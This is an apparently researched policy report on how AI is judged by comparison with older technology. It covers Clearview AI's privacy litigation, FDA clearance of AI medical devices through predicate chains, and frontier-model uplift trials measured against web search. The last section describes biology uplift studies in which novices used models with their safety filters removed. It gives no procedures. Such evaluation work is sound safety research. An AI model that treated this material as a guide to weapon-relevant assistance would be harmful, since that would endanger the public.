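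Canadian law exempts some "publicly available" information from the need for consent, but the regulations define the term narrowly, giving magazines, books and newspapers as examples. The commissioners held that the exemption did not cover social media. They also found Clearview's purpose inappropriate, a problem that consent would not have fixed. The company's use of the pictures was unrelated to why people had posted them, would often work against those people, and put them at risk of significant harm, although the vast majority would never be implicated in a crime.

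Clearview called these harms hypothetical and pointed to investigations of murder, terrorism and child sexual exploitation in which its product had helped. This is a better argument than the comparison with Google because it concerns what the product is for. It could support a law that lets police search faces under supervision, but it does little to justify free trials for private companies. The commissioners answered that false matches can damage reputations and that mass surveillance harms everyone in the database, whether or not anyone searches for them.

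The commissioners avoided the comparison, saying that they were investigating Clearview and had no opinion on the obligations of search engines. This left open whether their reading of the law would also prohibit Google, a question that became the central problem in Alberta four years later.

### The free-speech defence in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required companies since 2008 to get written consent before collecting biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and scans of face geometry. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under this law in 2020. The other plaintiffs included groups that work with survivors of sexual exploitation and with sex workers, who have particular reason to fear identification by strangers.

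In its *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss*, Clearview AI described itself as collecting public images and organising them "into a search engine". It argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covers this work. Two law professors, Volokh and Bambauer (2020), supported the motion in *Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law*.

The defence starts from the point that a Clearview result conveys information, namely that a similar face appears on a particular page. American courts had already treated search results as protected speech, including in *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), which Clearview cited. Protecting speech would mean little if a state could forbid the research behind it, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a state law restricting the use of pharmacy records for marketing. Illinois also lets a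 company analyse a public photograph for buildings or car models but not for faces. On this view, the state is choosing which facts people may learn, so a court should apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

The ACLU answered that the statute regulates a company's conduct, not its speech. In a brief in a related federal case, the ACLU (2021) also argued that faceprints, its term for the templates, are not publicly available information.

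In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson refused to dismiss the case. She accepted part of the defence, holding that making faceprints "involves expression and its predicates" and deserves some protection, according to the EFF. But she found the law content-neutral, so she applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test. The law met that test because its restrictions were limited to what was essential to protect people's privacy and security, according to Biometric Update. She also said that sharing information publicly does not free third parties to use it however they like. The law firm Willkie (2021) notes that she described another of Clearview's objections as, in effect, a claim to be "too big to comply".

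Her answer to the search cases is sound, though limited. *Zhang* concerned a search engine's choice of which pages to show, and the Illinois law does not restrict which pages Clearview may show. Nor does it prevent anyone from publishing a photograph or naming the person in it. *Sorrell* is harder to distinguish because it too concerned the use of data before anyone spoke. But the law in *Sorrell* singled out marketing and the companies that did it, while the Illinois law requires consent regardless of a company's message.

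EFF, which defends AI training by comparing it with search, had filed a brief against Clearview. The two positions are consistent because reasons for limiting copyright don't justify limiting privacy.

The ruling did not decide whether Clearview had broken the law, and no appeals court reviewed it. The parties settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and to withhold it from Illinois police for five years. A separate class action remains unresolved. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a settlement of that case, partly because people outside Illinois would have received comparatively "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

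### How concern for Google changed Alberta's privacy law

After the joint investigation, the commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia ordered Clearview to stop collecting pictures of people in their provinces and to delete those it had. Clearview challenged all three orders. The judgment in the Alberta case is the most revealing on the comparison with search. The law professor Scassa analyses it in detail in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*.

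In May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby of Alberta's Court of King's Bench held that the province's law applied to Clearview, which had marketed its service to Alberta police and collected pictures of Albertans. He also found it reasonable for the commissioner to read "publicly available" as excluding social media.

Clearview also argued that if the exemption was that narrow, it violated the freedom of expression guaranteed by Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Justice Feasby agreed that the Charter can protect even a bot's copying when it is part of a process that conveys meaning. The government therefore had to justify the restriction, and Feasby discussed Google at this stage of his analysis.

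Suppose a running club in Calgary posts its race results, with names and photographs, on its website. On the commissioner's reading, a search engine would need every runner's consent before it could index the page and show it in results, because the site is not a magazine, book, newspaper or anything similar. Justice Feasby thought this rule restricted far too much expression. He took judicial notice of the importance of search engines, meaning he accepted it as common knowledge without requiring evidence. He added that some people deliberately make their information easy to find, and that others can use privacy settings.

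He therefore struck the words about magazines, books and newspapers from the regulation, which left "publication" with its ordinary meaning, described by him as "something that has been intentionally made public". Because the old wording would also have restricted Google, Clearview, which had copied billions of faces, won a broader exemption for everyone who collects information from the web.

Clearview still lost, because Alberta's law also requires an organisation to collect and use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Justice Feasby compared the two requirements to a belt and suspenders, since each works without the other. He upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable and gave the company 50 days to report on its progress in complying with the order.

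The two requirements gave different results because the exemption depends on where information comes from, while the second requirement depends on what a company does with it. Google and Clearview copy the same pages, so a court could not widen the exemption for one without widening it for the other. Under the second requirement, Justice Feasby found Clearview very different from a search engine. He noted that this kind of finding applies to one organisation at a time, so a ruling against Clearview "does not threaten the operations of the internet".

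His method was a sensible way to test a rule, because a privacy law that forbids ordinary web search is probably too broad. But the case did not involve a search engine, so he heard little about how search engines handle personal information or whether a narrower exemption would have been enough. His remedy also reaches well beyond search. Scassa thinks it entirely possible that the judge would find that scraping the public web for AI training falls under the wider exemption and has a reasonable purpose.

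She calls the remedy a partial solution. The regulation still applies only where it is reasonable to assume that the person provided the information, and with party photographs and gossip it often isn't. She would prefer an exception for legitimate interests, as in European law, combined with duties to assess the effects on privacy. A legislature could write such an exception, but Justice Feasby was working with an existing regulation.

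The comparison to search engines worked against Clearview in British Columbia, where the Court of Appeal upheld the order on 18 February 2026. Clearview argued that the province's law could not constitutionally apply to it. The court answered that, if so, any company gathering personal information with a global search engine would also be immune from domestic privacy law, as Greer (2026) reports for The Canadian Press. Alberta's judge had instead worried that privacy law would restrict search engines too much.

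Alberta's Court of Appeal was due to hear the Alberta case on 9 October 2026, according to OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews*, and no ruling had appeared by early December. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall lists no decision yet in the Quebec challenge.

### Fines in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal information whether or not it is public. It also generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people, unless they explicitly consent or another narrow exception applies. The biometric template Clearview made from a picture therefore matters more under the GDPR than the picture itself, and Clearview could hardly argue that people had made their own templates public.

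The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024 for building an illegal database of faces and for telling people too little about it. The authority threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued, and warned Dutch organisations that using the service was also illegal. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Clearview had not objected to the decision, so it could no longer appeal. France, Italy and Greece had each fined the company €20 million in 2022. Vlačihová considers Clearview a test of whether Europe can enforce the GDPR, and thinks the test is going badly.

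The British case has been about jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned both decisions in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces and government agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling, as the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains. The Upper Tribunal held that working for foreign governments does not put a private company beyond the reach of British law, and that Clearview's activity is related to monitoring people's behaviour. The second finding matters because the UK GDPR covers a foreign company with no British customers only if its activity is related to such monitoring.

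Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company denies that its technology monitors behaviour and says that an order to delete data could end its business. The second claim is plausible. Clearview has said that it keeps no record of the nationality or location of the people in its pictures, so it would struggle to delete only British residents' data, although this difficulty comes from how it built its database.

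Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the charity Privacy International intervened to support the regulator. The charity argued that the appeal must fail if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people, since the company claims no immunity for its own activities. The court had not announced a judgment by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the first tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the company's practices were lawful.

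### Google Spain and the duties of a search engine

Clearview would have faced regulation in Europe even if regulators had accepted its comparison with Google. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, complained in 2010 that a Google search for his name brought up two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay debts. Spain's regulator let the newspaper keep the notices online but told Google to remove the links. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is responsible for the personal data it indexes, even if others have lawfully published it. People can ask the search engine to remove results for their name that are inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding them.

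The court found that Google does more than pass on what is already public, because a search for a name collects scattered pages into a structured overview of a person's life, which affects privacy more than any one page does. The same reasoning applies more strongly to Clearview, whose users can get such an overview of someone they cannot name.

In a 2019 case against the French regulator, the court held that the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data also apply to search engines, but only once somebody asks for a result to be removed. That limit suits search engines because they come across sensitive facts in pages other people wrote, whereas Clearview itself creates sensitive data about every face it finds.

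The remedy in *Google Spain* would also be much more drastic for Clearview. Google can remove a page from the results for a person's name and still show it for other searches. Clearview's customers search only by face, so the equivalent would be removing the person from the service altogether.

Canada has not yet settled whether search engines have a similar duty. In 2026 its privacy commissioner asked the Federal Court to order Google to remove particular results after the company refused to follow the commissioner's recommendations, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case*.

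## AI medical devices cleared as equivalents of older devices

Regulators could disregard Clearview's comparison with Google, but in American medical-device law, comparison with an accepted product is the legal test. A manufacturer may sell most moderate-risk devices once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The procedure is called 510(k), after a section of the statute.

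Nearly all medical AI reaches American hospitals by being cleared as equivalent to an older device. FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counts 1,553 of them, or 96%, as 510(k) clearances. Another 40 went through De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate and low to moderate risk. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, in which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and none uses generative AI. The list is incomplete because FDA finds the devices mainly by searching their public summaries for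 AI terms.

### How FDA decides that two devices are equivalent

FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards. Class III devices usually need premarket approval. Under a 1976 law, a new type of device starts in class III. If FDA finds it equivalent to a predicate, it joins the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements. The comparison therefore determines both whether the manufacturer can sell the device and which rules apply to it.

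FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guidance for manufacturers, puts the decision in this order:

1. Is there a lawful predicate? If not, the device can't use this route.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, FDA refuses.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, FDA refuses.
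5. If they do not, are the manufacturer's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one?

An AI device can pass this test even if its predicate contains no AI. Suppose an older program measures how much blood the heart pumps, but a technician has to trace the edge of the heart chamber on each image. In a newer program, a neural network traces the edge instead. The intended use is the same, but the network is a technological difference because FDA counts software features as technology, so the decision moves to the fourth step.

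FDA defines a different question as one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. Accuracy also mattered when the technician traced the outline, so the network arguably raises no different question. The manufacturer could then compare the network's outlines with experts' outlines on a few hundred scans. If the errors are no larger than the predicate's, FDA can clear the program.

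The fourth step depends on how broadly the reviewer words the question. A network may fail on every scan from a make of scanner missing from its training data, whereas a technician would probably adapt. A reviewer could treat this as a new question about training data or as part of the old question about accuracy. The judges in *ROSS* had a similar choice when they decided how broadly to describe the purpose of a legal search engine.

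FDA rarely refuses a device at this step. One example it gives of a refusal involves a laser that replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos. The laser produces heat, and its effect on embryos was not a question when FDA reviewed the mechanical tool. Refusals at the second step are uncommon too, and a new intended use accounts for about 10% of all findings that a device is not equivalent.

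A manufacturer may not use a "split predicate", which means taking the intended use from one device and the technology from another. The maker of the heart program, for example, could not have cited the older heart program for its purpose and an AI fracture detector for its neural network. This rule makes the comparison more disciplined than most in the copyright disputes. Developers faced no such rule when they switched between comparisons in their comments to the Copyright Office.

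### From broken bones to prostate cancer

A device that FDA has cleared as equivalent can become the predicate for a later device, so the comparisons form chains. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices that FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices went back to devices without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chains, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered these changes a safety concern.

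Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the chains for 98 programs that help radiologists triage, detect or diagnose disease. They read each program's public summary to find the predicate it named, then repeated this for each predicate until they reached the first device in the chain. The chains in the table begin with products that already used AI, so they show how the medical task can change even when the general technology stays the same.

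| First device | Intermediate device | Later device |
|---|---|---|
| OsteoDetect: broken bones | Transpara: breast cancer on mammograms | A program for detecting prostate cancer |
| OsteoDetect: broken bones | BoneView: broken bones | Critical Care: collapsed lung |
| QuantX: breast lesions | Koios DS for Breast: breast lesions on ultrasound | EchoGo Pro: coronary artery disease on ultrasound |

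FDA authorized OsteoDetect, which detects fractures, through De Novo review in 2018 as the first program of its type. The maker of Transpara, which detects breast lesions, then named OsteoDetect as its predicate. Both programs mark and assess suspicious areas on medical images, but for different diseases in different parts of the body. Transpara became the most common predicate for later programs of this type. Its predicate line includes eight programs for breast lesions and one for prostate cancer, which was a second change of body part.

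FDA can allow this because it separates a device's intended use (its general purpose) from its indications (the disease and patients it is for). FDA advises reviewers to pay particular attention to a change of body part or disease, but such a change creates a new intended use only if it raises different questions that prevent a meaningful comparison with the predicate.

Comparing a new device with an older one can help reviewers decide what to ask. A program that looks for fractures and one that looks for tumours raise many of the same questions, such as how often they miss something, how often they raise a false alarm, and whether radiologists do better with their help. But the answers have to come from tests of the new device, because OsteoDetect's record with broken bones is no guide to how many breast cancers Transpara will find.

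The number of mismatches also depends on how broadly one describes a function. Youssef and colleagues counted triage as one function, but treated detecting a fracture and detecting a breast lesion as two. They found no mismatches among the 67 triage programs, all of which go back to a single Viz.ai product that looked for signs of a stroke in the brain. Fewer than half of those programs examine the brain.

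Performance can also decline along a chain of predicates, even if the task stays the same. Suppose the first device finds 90 of every 100 tumours, and each successor may find up to two fewer than its predicate. The fifth successor could find just 80 and still have passed every comparison. The statute requires a new device to be as safe and effective as a lawful device, but a small study can't rule out a small decline. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, warn that risks could accumulate over generations in this way. The same can happen when developers judge each AI model's risk against that of the previous model. Comparing every device with a fixed standard as well as with its predicate would expose the decline.

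### What manufacturers disclose

Lin and colleagues also read the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Almost half (47%) did not describe any study's design. Only 24% gave the device's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had results for patients, such as survival.

These figures describe only what manufacturers disclosed publicly. FDA warns that the summaries leave out most of what an application may contain, so a study missing from a summary may still exist in a confidential file. FDA's reviewers can read that file, but a hospital choosing between two products can't. For 56 of the 98 programs they reviewed, Youssef and colleagues found no explanation of how the manufacturer had established the right answers used to score the software. Without that information, a reader can't judge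 what an accuracy figure means.

RAPS (2025), which covers regulatory affairs, describes a review of 903 listed devices by Siontis and colleagues. The review found that for almost a quarter of them, the manufacturer stated that it had no clinical study. Such a statement is stronger evidence of a gap than a summary that doesn't mention a study. But not every device needs a clinical study. A program that sharpens an image may need only technical tests, while one that tells a doctor whether a lump is cancerous needs much more.

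Even for programs that flag urgent cases, manufacturers rely mainly on testing the software alone, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*. They run the program on stored scans and measure its sensitivity, its false alarms and how long it takes to notify someone. Such a test can show that the software recognises a bleed in the brain, but not whether a busy radiologist reacts to the alert or whether the patient does better as a result.

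### What recalls can and cannot measure

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list to the agency's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

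Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. If manufacturers recalled 5% of validated devices, for example, they would recall about 13% of the others. The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for how many copies of each device were in use. People are more likely to find a fault in a widely used device. The result is a good reason to ask for validation, but it doesn't prove that missing validation caused the recalls.

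In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) report that flawed software design caused 42% of recalls of AI devices, compared with 32% for devices that depend on software. This is a fairer baseline than the 7% for 510(k) devices in general, most of which have little or no software.

Many of the recalls were also unrelated to AI. The 40 recalled devices that Lin and colleagues found included scanners with faulty locks, a probe whose handle might crack, and a machine loud enough to damage hearing. Muehlematter and colleagues concluded that only a few recalls might have affected the AI components.

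Defenders of the 510(k) route can point to the low numbers of recalls and adverse event reports. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 92% of AI devices go five years without a recall. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of adverse events for the 691 devices they studied, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

However, a low recall rate shows only that few devices have failed in ways that people noticed and reported, so it is a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy. An operator notices when a scanner's lock breaks, but if a program fails to mark a tumour that the radiologist also overlooks, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and nobody may connect it with the software. Even if someone did, a single miss is no evidence of a defect, since every program misses some tumours. Someone would have to compare many scans with the patients' later diagnoses to find out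 that a program misses too many.

### The petition to skip review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for radiology, asked FDA to waive some reviews of equivalence for four types of detection, diagnosis and triage software. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a manufacturer with an earlier clearance could have added new capabilities without another 510(k) submission, provided that it studied the products after they went on sale.

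Under the ordinary route, FDA compares one product with another, but the petition would have made a company's success with one product a reason to trust its later ones.

On 1 April 2026, FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. In a letter that Carey quotes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that a finding that one device is equivalent to another "does not automatically translate" into confidence in the manufacturer's later devices. A company that has built a good program for finding lung nodules needs different scans, different specialists and a different way of establishing the right answer when it builds one for strokes. FDA also rejected the idea that detection and diagnostic software are interchangeable. Detection software has to find a suspicious spot, while diagnostic software may have to score one the doctor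 has already marked, so the two need different tests.

FDA supported its argument with its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance testing methods or results. Many of those manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. The evidence covers only one product code, and some of the deficiencies may have been minor, but it counts against the claim that experienced companies no longer need checking. It also suggests that FDA examines a device's own test results and doesn't simply accept its resemblance to a predicate, which is the best answer to critics of predicate chains.

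Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. FDA replied that a patient's true condition is often unknown when the radiologist sees the software's output. In breast screening, for instance, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether a suspicious spot is cancer. For the same reason, few inaccurate programs would show up in the recall records.

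The company argued for the exemption on the grounds that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. It blames regulation for the low figure in *Closing the AI innovation gap*. But FDA has already authorised more than 1,200 AI devices for radiology, so a lack of cleared products can't be the main obstacle. Youssef and colleagues think doctors have been slow to adopt the software partly because they doubt it is safe and effective. If so, less review could slow adoption further.

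Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America accepted that the petition described real problems but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. According to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026), FDA concluded that it had no legal power to grant the request. The agency suggested that manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan instead. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them, and FDA reviews the plan along with the original device.

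In January 2021, shortly before leaving office, the first Trump administration proposed to exempt broad classes of AI and detection software from 510(k) review. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that the Biden administration dropped the plan after radiology groups and others objected.

### The case for the 510(k) route

The lawyer Shapiro (2014) defends 510(k) as the right approach for most devices in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. At the time, about 98% of the devices that needed review before sale went through it. One argument for 510(k) is that FDA can rely partly on its earlier judgment that the older device, or predicate, was reasonably safe and effective, and concentrate on what has changed. The manufacturer has to supply more evidence as the important differences increase.

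FDA can also relax the requirements for a whole type of device when it judges that special controls are enough. Its *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved certain detection programs from class III to class II. The detection programs that Youssef and colleagues studied all trace back to one such product, RapidScreen RS-2000, which entered the market through premarket approval, the strictest review. This is a much better use of precedent than the line from fractures to prostate cancer, because the original device passed that review and the researchers found no change of function in the devices that followed.

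The other argument is speed. The database entry for one of Harrison.ai's own triage products shows that the FDA received the submission on 28 November 2025 and cleared it 95 days later, on 3 March 2026 (FDA, 2026). The company's petition was pending the whole time. A manufacturer could not run a clinical trial that quickly, so patients get both good and bad programs sooner.

FDA has known about this trade-off since at least 1986, when its memo *Premarket Notification Review Program* discussed both the danger of judging equivalence too broadly and the burden of judging it too narrowly. Neither experience nor speed justifies the broadest comparisons. Experience with a predicate is useful to the extent that the new device does the same thing, and it is of little use when the disease, the body part and the software have all changed.

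### Direct evidence from breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) is a good example of evidence that doesn't depend on a predicate. It reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist normally read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. The software was a later version of Transpara, the program FDA had cleared by comparison with a fracture detector.

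Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. The trial's interim results had also shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as ecancer noted in January 2026.

The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. This matters because a program can find more cancers by detecting slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. If it also finds dangerous tumours earlier, interval cancers should become less common. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not increase interval cancers, but only weak evidence that it reduced them.

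Women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the results. The trial also tested the software together with the people who used it, which a test on stored scans can't do. It did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer. Its results may not carry over fully to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so there would be no saving from replacing a second reader.

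Transpara's success does not show that the comparison with OsteoDetect was sound, because FDA could have made the same comparison for a much worse program. Only tests on mammograms could have distinguished the two programs. Requiring a trial like Transpara's for every device would be impractical, however. That trial began recruiting in 2021, and its full results were published almost five years later. A manufacturer may have replaced its software several times by then.

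Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could either require manufacturers to test devices on new patients before clearance or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies direct confirming evidence. The second option would preserve most of the route's speed, because a manufacturer could still begin selling a device based on a comparison with an older one.

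## Dangerous capabilities measured against a web search

A maker of medical AI compares its product with an older device to show that it works just as well. Developers of general-purpose models use comparisons with older technology to show that their models are no more dangerous. When people worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers, developers often answer that the same person could find the same information with a search engine.

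Amazon used this comparison in its February 2025 safety policy. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depended on whether a model gave people material help beyond public research or existing tools, "such as internet search". Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) quote the clause in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a review of company policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation.

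The comparison relies on marginal risk, the risk a new system adds over a stated baseline. Suppose an attacker has a 10 in 10,000 chance of success with a search engine, and a 12 in 10,000 chance with both a search engine and a model. The absolute risk is 12 in 10,000, but the model's marginal risk is 2 in 10,000. If the model only repeats what a search would find, its marginal risk is zero, even though an attack remains possible. Researchers call the extra help a model gives "uplift".

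People tolerate the help that search engines give wrongdoers because search is very useful, and because someone who finds a document still has most of the work to do. No court or legislature has decided that this amount of help is acceptable. An AI model can also answer follow-up questions and suggest why an experiment failed. Researchers can test by experiment whether this makes a difference.

### From open models to company policies

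Marginal risk became a common term during the debate over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Critics warned that users could remove such a model's safeguards. Defenders replied that a dangerous-sounding answer is little evidence of added risk if a textbook contains the same information. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues helped establish the term with their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

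*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one. It recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that the right baseline is often unclear, since it could exclude current AI systems, include only competitors' systems, or include the company's own as well.

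In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (February 2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advised developers to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing each model with "appropriate base cases". Developers still have to decide which base case is appropriate.

Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. None of the report's eight key principles specifies a baseline for risk. But the report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluations and evidence from simulations and adversarial testing as well as from harm that has already happened. Such evaluations could check a developer's claim that its model adds little to what a search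 engine offers.

Meanwhile, companies were writing marginal risk into their safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these documents typically cover a few severe and irreversible risks and set thresholds at which a company may pause development or deployment until it has sufficient protections.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares two groups of people who attempt the same task. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use AI models. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, and assessors judge the results without knowing which tools each person had. If 15 of 100 people succeed with models and 10 of 100 succeed without them, the risk ratio is 1.5.

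Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for models, can't replace such trials. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a beginner could use those answers to do successful laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus, and received goals but no instructions. The group with AI used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous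 requests.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, but nine successes were too few to measure the effect precisely. The results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results favoured the models slightly. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, people with models were more likely to reach the step. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

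Models helped beginners much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks. Accuracy was about 5% for those with only the internet and just over 17% for those with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

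| Trial | Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: 153 novices | Completed the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues: 153 novices | Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*: 57 novices | Average score on a virology test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*: 57 novices | Average score on a test about human pathogens | 41.3% | 10.4% |
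| *LLM Novice Uplift*: 57 novices | Average score on long virology tasks | 53.4% | 58.2% |

Most other trials have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts, neither of which found significant uplift. One laboratory study had only eight participants, and another had ten. Another trial reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

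The figures are not directly comparable because the trials measured different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that uplift is large for obtaining information but low and uncertain for the whole process of making a weapon. Uplift also depends on who uses the AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a state programme may gain less in relative terms than a lone beginner, because it already has specialists and equipment, but even a modest improvement to a state programme could matter more.

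### What the largest trial missed

Hong and colleagues' result seems to strongly support the comparison with search, at least for beginners in 2025. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which people can't get from text. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at the research organisations RAND and SecureBio re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that a lack of practical skill only partly explained the result (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026).

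They focused on a step that participants could complete entirely on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting this step right, and only 12 of them went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Among people who got the step right, the success rate in the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%. Models had often given wrong advice, but the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

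This makes the trial weak evidence about current models, though it doesn't prove that the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, since they might have made practical mistakes later. A finding that a model adds little to a web search applies only to the models tested, and a developer can't extend it to a later model without a new trial.

An uplift ratio also doesn't measure how much more often disasters will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The forecasters associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

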